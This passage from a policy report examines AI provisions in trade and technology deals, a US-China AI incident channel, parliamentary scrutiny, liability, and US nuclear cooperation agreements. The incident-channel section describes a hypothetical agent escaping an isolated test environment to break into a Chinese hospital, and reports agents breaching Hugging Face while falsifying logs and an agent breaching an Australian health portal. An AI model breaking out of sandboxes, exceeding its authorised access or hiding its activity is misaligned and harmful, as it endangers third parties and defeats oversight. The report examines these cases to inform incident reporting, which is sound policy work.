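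The industry wants the clause mainly to prevent such copying. Even BEUC accepts that forced disclosure tends to lead to intellectual property theft. A company cannot get a secret back once a competitor has read it, and suing in the courts of the country that took it may be hopeless. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that intellectual property rights are difficult to enforce abroad.

Under a similar rule in the trade agreement that Britain and Switzerland concluded in 2026, neither country can make disclosure of source code or cryptographic material a condition of doing business. British technology companies welcomed the rule, and the industry body techUK called the agreement a good deal for the sector in its *Global Tech & Trade Policy Update*, although the governments had published only factsheets. Jones and colleagues warn that rules against prescribing particular cryptographic algorithms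 could stop a government from requiring companies to adopt quantum-resistant encryption.

Switzerland is not known for stealing software, so the clause probably does little to protect British companies there. Its supporters can reply that each agreement sets a precedent for the next. Project DISCO, an American technology industry blog, favours a possible US-UK digital agreement partly because of the precedent it would set. It also expresses hope that the agreement would support "moderating approaches to regulating AI", which goes well beyond preventing theft.

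### Digital commitments in the American tariff deals

In 2025 the US used tariff threats to obtain promises on digital policy. Giardini (2025) collected the texts available up to the start of December in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, a study for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert. The table gives his counts, which include some announcements and statements of intent as well as finished agreements.

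| Commitment | Number of deals |
|---|---|
| Support a permanent WTO ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions | 10 |
| Let data flow across borders | 8 |
| Impose no digital services tax, or none that discriminates against American companies | 7 |
| Impose no customs duties on electronic transmissions | 5 |
| Avoid discrimination against American companies or digital products | 5 |
| Do not force American companies to give access to source code | 2 |

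None of these commitments is specifically about AI. Giardini found mentions of AI mainly in the Technology Prosperity Deals, with their "pro-innovation" wording, and in the investment memoranda, which list it among the sectors eligible for Japanese and Korean investment. He expected later deals to cover AI rules.

The two source code clauses could nevertheless affect AI considerably. Cambodia and Malaysia each agreed not to require American companies to give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. This wording is much broader than the ban in the Ukrainian agreement. It could plausibly cover model weights, training data and unpublished test results, and perhaps an unreleased model that a government wanted to test.

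The exception for regulators is narrower than the ban. A regulator or court may obtain source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination or legal proceeding. The exception does not mention weights, so it would not cover a Cambodian rule requiring every American developer to submit its weights before launch. A rule requiring source code from every developer could also be challenged as not specific enough. Jones and colleagues report the same criticism of earlier American agreements, whose case-by-case exceptions left no room for routine checks before a product goes on sale.

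Malaysia secured more exceptions than Cambodia, covering government procurement, commercial contracts, software for critical infrastructure, prudential measures and legally required changes to code. A footnote elsewhere in the digital section confirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest. Both countries must also consult the US before entering a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", so the US may influence their later agreements on AI too.

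A promise in a tariff deal does not always change national policy. Malaysia agreed not to impose discriminatory digital taxes, but its trade ministry says it never agreed to abolish its 6 percent tax on digital services. Ten deals supported making the WTO ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions permanent, but the ban lapsed in 2026 because Brazil and the US could not agree, according to techUK's *Global Tech & Trade Policy Update* for May.

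The European Parliament's trade committee wanted the EU's tariff cuts under the deal to expire in March 2028 and to apply only while American tariffs stayed at or below 15 percent, according to Ciofu (2026) in *Global Tech & Trade Policy Update*. She also noted that a US Supreme Court ruling on the president's tariff powers had left the legal position uncertain.

Countries have also changed policy without promising anything. Canada withdrew its 3 percent digital tax in June 2025 to keep negotiations going. Giardini compared the eight months before and after a February 2025 White House memorandum against foreign digital rules. Recorded developments in direct digital taxation fell by more than half, and new restrictions on data flows fell by about a quarter. He does not claim that the memorandum caused these changes. He also notes reports that Britain delayed its AI law to align with the US.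 If so, the delay would be a bigger concession on AI safety than anything in the signed tariff deals.

### American pressure on British digital rules

Britain's Digital Services Tax takes 2 percent of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. A company pays only if its worldwide digital revenue exceeds £500 million and more than £25 million of that comes from Britain. Lester reports in *Donald Trump threatens 100% tariff on UK over digital tax* that the tax raised over £800 million in 2024–25. Most of the companies that pay it are American.

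The May 2025 trade deal did not change Britain's digital services tax, but in it the two governments agreed to negotiate "an ambitious set of digital trade provisions". The dispute over the tax contributed to the suspension of the Technology Prosperity Deal that December and intensified in 2026. Sutherland (2026) reported that President Trump threatened a "big tariff" in April unless Britain dropped the tax. The Treasury called the tax "fair" and "proportionate", according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026).

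Trump then threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax. He wrote that the tariff would "supersede Trade Deals", whether or not they had been signed. His message concerned European countries that were about to introduce a tax. Britain had already introduced one in 2020, but Lester reported the message as a threat to Britain too. Britain exports roughly £60 billion of goods to the US each year, so it could lose far more from the tariff than it raises from the tax.

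In August the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the tariff threats over Britain's digital services tax were "not a bluff", according to The Spectator Australia's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026). *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported that Andy Burnham's new government had signalled it was willing to reconsider the tax. Politico, as cited by Kirkwood, reported that Britain would replace the tax once a "global solution" existed. In September British campaign groups asked the government to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies, according to Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026).

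A tax has little to do with whether an AI model is safe. The Online Safety Act is more relevant because it requires platforms to assess the risks of their services and lets the regulator, Ofcom, obtain information about how they work. *Written Evidence UK trade with the US* (2026), from the American technology industry association CCIA, also criticises Britain's digital competition law and policies that CCIA considers harmful to encryption.

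In October 2026 the Trade Justice Movement, a British campaign group, published research on what a US-UK deal might do to online safety. Its director, Wills, sets out the argument in *Our children’s online safety shouldn’t depend on a deal with Donald Trump*. He expects the US to seek rules that protect software and algorithms from government scrutiny, as in its other recent agreements. A platform could then refuse to explain its algorithm to Ofcom, and the US could challenge Britain for insisting. The US might also challenge the planned ban on social media for under-16s as discriminatory, since the largest platforms are American.

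Wills concedes that a challenge might fail. Much depends on the wording, which neither government has published. Under a clause like Ukraine's, Ofcom could obtain code for any investigation or examination and ask for written explanations at any time. A clause like Cambodia's would protect far more of a platform's information, and its exception would cover only code and algorithms in specific cases. Wills is more persuasive about the political effect, because ministers might weaken a rule to avoid a dispute or a tariff even if they expected to win before a panel. He wants the government to publish its aims and red lines, including how it would protect AI regulation.

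### Binding limits and non-binding promises

Governments have made legally binding commitments not to demand source code, but have only said that they "intend" to test models together. Ukraine could probably take Britain to arbitration for demanding a company's code without a valid reason, while Australia has no legal remedy if Canada never tests models with it.

The imbalance affects safety testing less than this contrast suggests. Under the newer British clauses, regulators can inspect code before a product goes on sale, and black-box tests do not need code. Britain's clauses do not protect American developers as such. The EU has source code clauses in force and still has legal powers to examine models. No government appears to have brought a formal dispute over a source code clause.

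The limits matter more for independent auditors, civil society groups and countries that accepted the American wording. Cambodia gave up powers over the most capable models before it had much chance to decide how to regulate them. The United States did not promise in return to share test results with Cambodia or warn it about a dangerous model.

The size of the American market gives the US economic leverage that may constrain regulation more than any of these clauses, and that leverage would remain if every source code clause were removed. Britain has no source code clause with the US, yet it reportedly delayed an AI law and offered to discuss a tax that its trade deal had left unchanged.

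Better drafting could still correct part of the imbalance. Jones and colleagues propose an article under which both governments "shall uphold and respect the right to regulate", including to address harms from AI. Negotiators could add that nothing in the agreement prevents either government from requiring safety evaluations of the most capable models before release, or from obtaining the weights and records that its testers need. This would make it much harder for a developer's home government to challenge the other government's testing, though it would not oblige either government to test.

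## Incident notification between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which the American technology deals with Britain and Japan do not include. The two countries have no technology partnership, and Washington tries to keep its best chips from China. Earlier that month, on 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. Beijing called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

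### The 2024 talks and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023 (Li, *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the delegations that met in Geneva the following May as badly matched. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

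In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his own restraint depend on the other's. The two governments already favoured the policy, so they had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This made the statement easy to reach, but neither country had to change anything. The statement does not cover AI that helps officers identify an incoming missile, although a false alarm from such a system could lead a human to make a terrible decision.

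The two governments then let the official talks lapse. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another round.

### The agreement of September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement before the White House had formally announced it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

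On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, Bessent said the US had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry described the two men's talks as the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultations, according to World Journal's *美中經貿磋商達多項共識 就AI首次對話*. This gives AI the attention of very senior officials, but they also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, so either side could delay the AI work to win trade concessions, much as Washington did with the British technology deal.

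The written agreement followed Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines. The two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

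China's version, the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical to the US version, except that it uses the term "AI" and puts the next exchange "in" November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

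Neither government set a date for opening the channel. They also did not specify the types of incident it would cover or the information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026; Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to a separate item in the Chinese account, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

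The leaders' remarks suggest different ambitions. Xi wanted the two countries to guard jointly against AI misuse. Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, because it was ahead, he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government can report accidents without sharing its technology, but Trump's position would make it hard for the US to explain in detail how an American model caused one.

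### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. The Chinese side recorded in writing a pledge to cooperate more on AI and a plan to develop the wider relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two leaders and Russia's president also issued a declaration that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised talks to reduce nuclear risks, as Global Times reported in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

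Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua reported that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

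If Bessent described it accurately, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But nobody has defined a "major" action, so a general could argue that a drone choosing and attacking a single truck does not count as one.

Trump said the next day that the two countries could work together on safeguards, and that "Whoever wins SI wins". It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as the November round of the AI dialogue, or whether the incident channel has opened.

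### What a working channel needs

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that designated contacts, incident classifications and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

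| Requirement | What it settles | Public by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on companies to report | How a government finds out | Partly, in separate domestic rules |
| Definition of an incident | Which kinds of event count | No |
| Threshold for notification | How serious an event must be | No |
| Named contacts | Who sends and receives a warning | No |
| Protection of information | What the recipient may do with it | No |
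| Response procedure | What each side does next, and how fast | No |

The domestic reporting rules in the United States and China were not written for notifying the other country. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a public authority within 24 hours. Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. In China, rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules mainly concern attacks on the operator's own systems.

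Experts disagree about what should count as an incident. Triolo would include an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. An agent that copied files from a Shanghai university without authorisation would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

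The reporting threshold matters because a channel can fail from too many messages as well as too few. Officials might soon stop reading the reports if each side sent one every time an AI agent guessed a login, but if both waited until an incident clearly threatened national security, the first warning could arrive after the damage was done.

Protecting the information in a warning may be the hardest requirement. The most useful warning would explain how the agent got in, so that the other country could fix the same weakness elsewhere. But that explanation could also help the recipient's hackers. VOA reports that Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

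### When an agent breaks into a hospital

Suppose a developer in San Francisco is testing an agent's hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment. On a Friday evening, the agent gets onto the internet, breaks into a hospital's records system in Chengdu and locks the staff out for nine hours. A warning would have to pass through several intermediaries.

1. **The developer discovers the break-in.** This could take days. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.
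2. **The developer tells an American authority.** If a patient died because doctors could not see her records, California's law would probably apply. If the hospital merely postponed appointments, the developer might have no duty to report. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government, but it does not have to.
3. **Washington decides whether to tell Beijing.** The two governments have published no threshold, and the US has not said which agency decides.
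4. **An American official contacts a Chinese one.** Neither government has publicly named a contact. Bessent could call He Lifeng, who would then have to find someone who understands hospital networks.
5. **Both sides respond.** The developer has to shut down the agent and preserve its records, and the hospital needs to know whether the agent left anything behind. No published procedure sets out who must do this, or when.

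The hospital would report the attack to the Chinese authorities, so Beijing could learn of it well before Washington. Beijing might know only that the attack came from American servers, which could make it look like the work of the American government. The channel would be most valuable here, because a Chinese official could ask what had happened before anyone retaliated. But no public rule requires the Americans to answer.

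A break-in by a Chinese model could be even harder to trace. Chinese models are almost all open, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, and their developers cannot see what users do with them. If someone in Berlin modified one and it broke into a water company in Texas, the Chinese developer might have no record of the break-in, leaving the Chinese government with nothing to report. A duty on developers to report incidents works much better for models they run on their own servers.

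### Lessons from Cold War agreements

Journalists have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The original Washington-Moscow hotline was a teleprinter link. After some messages took many hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments set up the link in June 1963 through a short memorandum of understanding, which specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. Operators tested the line every hour. Written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the danger of a mistranslated remark.

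Later US-Soviet agreements specified what to report. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for ships and aircraft operating close to each other, including a ban on simulated attacks. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

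These arrangements were usable because they covered a narrow subject and the people responsible for them practised using them. The governments also owned the missiles and ships, so they did not depend on private companies to learn of an incident. The AI channel could copy the narrow subject and the hourly tests, but much of the information it needs belongs to companies.

China and the US have had direct lines before, with poor results. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A technical link would not have helped in either case if Chinese officials did not want to talk until their leaders had settled on a position.

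### The case for starting small

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a regular exchange between technical experts, without bargaining. Each country would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, then decide for itself what to adopt. They suggest starting with the use of AI for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and with AI errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the dialogue, and would not press China to restrict its open models.

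*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses topics by whether working together on them would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It identifies shared protocols and research on verification, meaning ways to check what the other side is doing, as promising. An incident channel consists mostly of shared protocols, so it should be among the safer subjects, though it would become riskier if one side had to describe a real vulnerability.

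Other specialists disagree about how far the talks should go. Triolo thinks the governments could define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider that too ambitious for the next phase. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, has called for agreements that would modestly constrain American AI and probably constrain China's too. But after the September summit, he said its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

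The best argument for a minimal mechanism is that it requires little trust. According to Sun, the two sides only have to acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities". A hospital administrator in either country wants to know if an agent is loose in the network, whatever she thinks of the other government. Officials who meet regularly may also find it easier to talk in an emergency. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

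A channel that exists mainly on paper could reassure people more than it should. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the channel lacked private-sector involvement and that he doubted the two sides would use it effectively. He expected it to do little to reduce competition. Politicians could still cite it as a reason not to impose stricter rules on developers. A government could also use it to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, and without agreed evidence the other side would struggle to tell the difference.

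Starting small still seems worthwhile, because the most important missing parts are easy to put in place. The two governments could name a contact in each capital and exchange a test message every week without revealing any secrets. If they have not done even that by the middle of 2027, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

### Incident notification between allies

Allies have made few written commitments to notify each other of AI incidents. The American deals with Britain and Japan do not require either side to notify the other, and the agreements between testing institutes allow warnings but do not require them. Britain and Canada come closest with their plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, but they have not published what must be reported or by when.

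Allies arguably need a formal channel less, since their intelligence and cyber security agencies already talk every day, but those agencies can pass on only what they know. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would have shortened that delay only if OpenAI had told Washington first.

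## Oversight, liability and enforcement

When a government does not do what it planned under a technology partnership, its partner can complain or withhold something in return. Parliaments, auditors and people harmed by an AI system have far fewer options, and they often do not know exactly what the governments agreed to.

### What governments publish

| What the public can read | Examples |
|---|---|
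| The full text | US-UK, US-Japan and US-Sweden Technology Prosperity Deals; Australia-Canada memorandum; UK-Norway statement |
| An official summary or announcement | US-UK institute agreement of 2024; Australia-UK memorandum; US-UAE AI framework; Canada-South Korea memorandum |
| Accounts by the press or other third parties | US-Saudi AI partnership; China-Brazil AI memorandum |
| Only the fact that terms exist | Security conditions on chip exports to G42 and Humain |

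The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal became public on the day the governments signed it, according to a question on Parallel Parliament, so outsiders could not read the wording in time to influence it. Nick Dearden of the campaign group Global Justice Now had complained that "We have not seen the text of the deal", as Common Dreams (2025) reported. He feared, among other things, that Britain had agreed to drop its digital services tax, but the published memorandum contains no such promise.

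### Scrutiny in the British Parliament

Britain's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives Parliament 21 sitting days to object to a treaty before ratification. If either House objects, the government must explain why it wants to ratify anyway. Only an objection from the Commons then starts a new 21-day period, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. The Commons can therefore block a treaty by objecting repeatedly, and the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) confirm that its vote can make ratification unlawful. However, the PoliticsHome opinion article *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties* calls Britain an international outlier in how little say it gives its legislature.

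The 2010 Act does not cover memoranda of understanding, but some members of the Lords have argued that an older practice does. In 1924 the minister Arthur Ponsonby promised to lay treaties before Parliament and to inform it of other serious international commitments. The Act replaced the first promise, but these members believe the second survives. In 2022 the government told them that it had never accepted any constitutional convention of routinely publishing non-binding arrangements or submitting them to scrutiny (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

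The chair of a Lords committee has since complained that it was seeing more and more small agreements and could not formally scrutinise those the government called non-binding, such as the US-UK pharmaceutical deal (UK Parliament). In a March 2026 debate on the committee's report, a speaker pointed out that Parliament's enhanced procedures for trade agreements apply only to those formally classed as free trade agreements, and so miss smaller deals on digital trade or technology (Westminster Brief, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*).

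Parliament can therefore vote on a treaty that limits what a regulator may ask of an AI developer, but has no formal say over a memorandum on testing the developer's models. Its members can still question ministers, who choose how much to say in reply. Much of what the public knows about the suspension of the US-UK deal comes from ministers' answers and letters.

There is a reasonable case for keeping MoUs out of the treaty process. One witness told a UK parliamentary committee that differences in regulation are a bigger obstacle for small technology companies than tariffs, and that governments need non-binding MoUs alongside trade agreements to reduce them. Officials would sign fewer MoUs if each one took 21 sitting days. The trade policy research centre CITP suggests that Parliament should scrutinise a wider range of documents, but that committees in both Houses should first sift them to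 find the ones that deserve thorough attention. The sift might clear an MoU on staff exchanges in a day and send one on AI policy to a hearing.

### Reports to the US Congress

American law goes further on disclosure. Since 2023, the amended Case-Zablocki Act has required the State Department to send Congress, usually monthly, the texts of "qualifying non-binding instruments" as well as binding agreements. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of a foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The department must also publish these texts after they become operative.

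The Technology Prosperity Deals seem significant enough to qualify. A narrow agreement between testing institutes might not qualify unless a committee leader asked for it. The law also exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so it probably does not cover the September 2026 AI partnership between the Pentagon and the British Ministry of Defence.

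The publication rule's deadline might never have arrived for the US-UK deal, because the deal becomes operative only alongside progress on a separate trade agreement. The White House published the deal anyway. Congress receives these texts for information and does not vote on them, but it could still hold hearings or refuse to fund the work.

### Progress measures and audits

Under the White House text of the US-UK deal, officials are to "assess progress" every year and use the assessment to plan the next phase of joint work. The AI section sets no benchmarks for this assessment. If the two testing institutes exchanged one employee for a month, the governments could report that as progress, and an auditor would have no agreed figure with which to dispute it.

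Useful metrics would be fairly easy to define. The governments could count joint tests of unreleased models, or record how many days pass between discovering a dangerous ability and warning the partner. They could report these numbers without revealing any test results.

No national audit office appears to have published an audit of a bilateral AI partnership, and parliamentary findings so far concern the scrutiny process, not what any partnership has achieved. This is partly because the partnerships are new and partly because spending is hard to audit under agreements that commit no funds.

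### Remedies for people harmed

The US-UK deal has no clause on liability or disputes. Neither it nor the other published AI partnerships give injured people a right to compensation, so anyone harmed has to rely on ordinary law.

If a hospital group in Nairobi bought a medical model through the American export programme, and the model recommended a dangerous dose that injured a patient, the patient could sue the hospital in Kenya. Suing the American developer would be harder. She would have to persuade a Kenyan court that it had jurisdiction over the company, obtain technical records kept in California, and then ask an American court to enforce the judgment. If she sued in the US instead, the developer could ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Kenya was the more suitable place to hear it.

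A patient in Lyon would have a better chance of compensation because the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and expressly includes AI. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can usually claim against an importer or representative inside it. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that the product was defective. This protection comes from European law, so France would not need a partnership with the US to provide it.

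Governments could still use partnerships to help people outside the EU by requiring exporters to carry insurance, appoint a local representative who can be sued, and keep the records a court would need. They could do this without agreeing on how to measure a model's dangerous abilities.

### How a US nuclear cooperation agreement works

Civil nuclear cooperation is a useful comparison because it also involves US exports of technology that is both commercially valuable and dangerous. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids significant exports, such as reactors and reactor fuel, unless the US has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the recipient. The US has 26 of these "123 agreements", covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

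*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a report from Congress's research service, describes the process for making nuclear cooperation agreements. An agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons must normally meet nine criteria. The partner has to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and protect the material against theft. It must not use American exports for explosives or any other military purpose. It also needs American consent before it transfers material to another country, enriches it or reprocesses it. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

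The president sends Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement with an assessment of whether it could help spread nuclear weapons. Congress then has 90 days of session to review it. If the agreement meets all nine criteria, it can take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. If the president has exempted the agreement from any of the criteria, Congress must vote to approve it. This makes weaker agreements harder to approve, and none of the AI partnerships has this feature.

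Exports under an approved agreement still need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which checks many of the same conditions again. By law, the US must stop nuclear exports to a country without nuclear weapons if the president determines that it has tested a nuclear device, abandoned inspections or seriously violated its inspection agreement. The president may waive this requirement, but Congress then has 60 days of session to overrule him.

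### The 2009 agreement with the UAE

The UAE accepted more than the law required. Article 7 of the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009) bars the UAE from enriching or reprocessing nuclear material on its territory. President Obama said no partner had accepted such a ban in this kind of agreement before.

The US also refused to license any exports under the agreement until the UAE brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force. Ordinary inspections cover places where a country has declared nuclear material. The protocol gives inspectors wider access, including to research sites and uranium mines, and helps them look for undeclared activities. The UAE brought the protocol into force on 20 December 2010, a year after the agreement took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United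 Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

If the IAEA stopped inspecting, the two countries would have to set up an equivalent system, under which the US could review facility designs, demand records and send its own inspectors. If the UAE seriously violated the main terms, the US could end cooperation, terminate the agreement on 90 days' notice and demand its equipment and material back, for which it would have to pay fair market value. It would also have to consider whether the violation was deliberate, and try to give the UAE a chance to correct an accidental one.

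The two governments also signed an AI partnership in 2025, so the table compares what the same pair of countries agreed on each technology.

| Subject | Nuclear agreement, 2009 | AI partnership, 2025, and related chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Few firm duties in the framework; American export law binds exporters |
| Review by Congress | 90 days of session, with power to block | No comparable review |
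| Outside inspection | IAEA | No independent inspector named; G42 runs the daily checks and BIS monitors |
| Forbidden activity | Enrichment, reprocessing and military use | Certain uses and customers, under chip rules |
| After a violation | End of cooperation and a right to demand items back | Loss of a licence or of approved status |
| After the agreement ends | Main controls continue while the material remains | No published provision |

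Article 15 of the nuclear agreement leaves disputes to negotiation or another peaceful method that both sides accept, and the agreement does not provide for a court. The UAE's main reason to comply is that the US can stop supplying it and demand the return of equipment it has supplied. An AI agreement could therefore have serious consequences for violations without creating an international tribunal.

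The agreement also has no compensation scheme for people injured in an accident. Governments cover that in separate treaties. One of these, which both the US and the UAE have joined, generally makes a plant's operator liable even if it was not at fault. Governments thus spread nuclear safety provisions over several instruments, but the cooperation agreement still contains many of them.

### The Saudi agreement

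American and Saudi ministers signed a 30-year nuclear agreement in July 2026, after more than a decade of talks. It requires inspections but omits both extra conditions that the UAE accepted. The fullest public analysis comes from the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal.

Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. Instead, IAEA inspectors will get extra access to "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate. Inspectors must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The association thinks they would have no right to visit a suspicious building elsewhere. Saudi Arabia might be able to enrich uranium to 5 percent after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree, and to 20 percent after a second study. Two letters on how the agreement will work are classified. JNS's *House Dems introduce resolution to disapprove Saudi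 nuclear deal* reports that eighteen senators, including two Republicans, asked for their release and said they were "aware of no precedent" for withholding such letters.

In its assessment, the administration calls the terms strong. The White House says the deal is only for civilian purposes and will benefit American industry, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*.

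President Trump sent the Saudi civilian nuclear agreement to Congress on 24 August, and the review period ends on 13 or 14 December, depending on the account. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reported that in early December, Senate aides expected a close vote on a resolution to block it. The resolution's sponsor, Senator Jeff Merkley, said the House would not have time to vote before the deadline. Even if Congress does not block it, the agreement will take effect only when the two governments exchange letters, and Trump has suggested he may wait until Saudi Arabia normalises relations with Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The agreement's text does not require normalisation. Democrats will control both chambers from January and could make the agreement difficult to carry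 out, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

The case shows two weaknesses in the oversight system. The Additional Protocol is not one of the nine criteria, so the administration could drop it without needing a congressional vote of approval. A separate law required a report justifying the decision, which the administration submitted in November 2025. Congress also had less control than the length of the review period suggests, because most of that period fell around recesses and an election.

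The UAE may also want its own terms changed. In 2009 the US promised to treat the UAE no less favourably than any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If Saudi Arabia gets a route to enrichment, the UAE will have a good argument for one too. Governments negotiating AI safety terms would face the same problem, since a concession to one buyer soon becomes a precedent for the next.

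### Nuclear material, AI models and chips

In the nuclear section of the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal, the governments "continue to support the highest standards of safety, security and non-proliferation" and plan more joint work on non-proliferation and security. The AI section has no equivalent sentence. Its closest wording is about using evaluations to encourage adoption and improve collective security.

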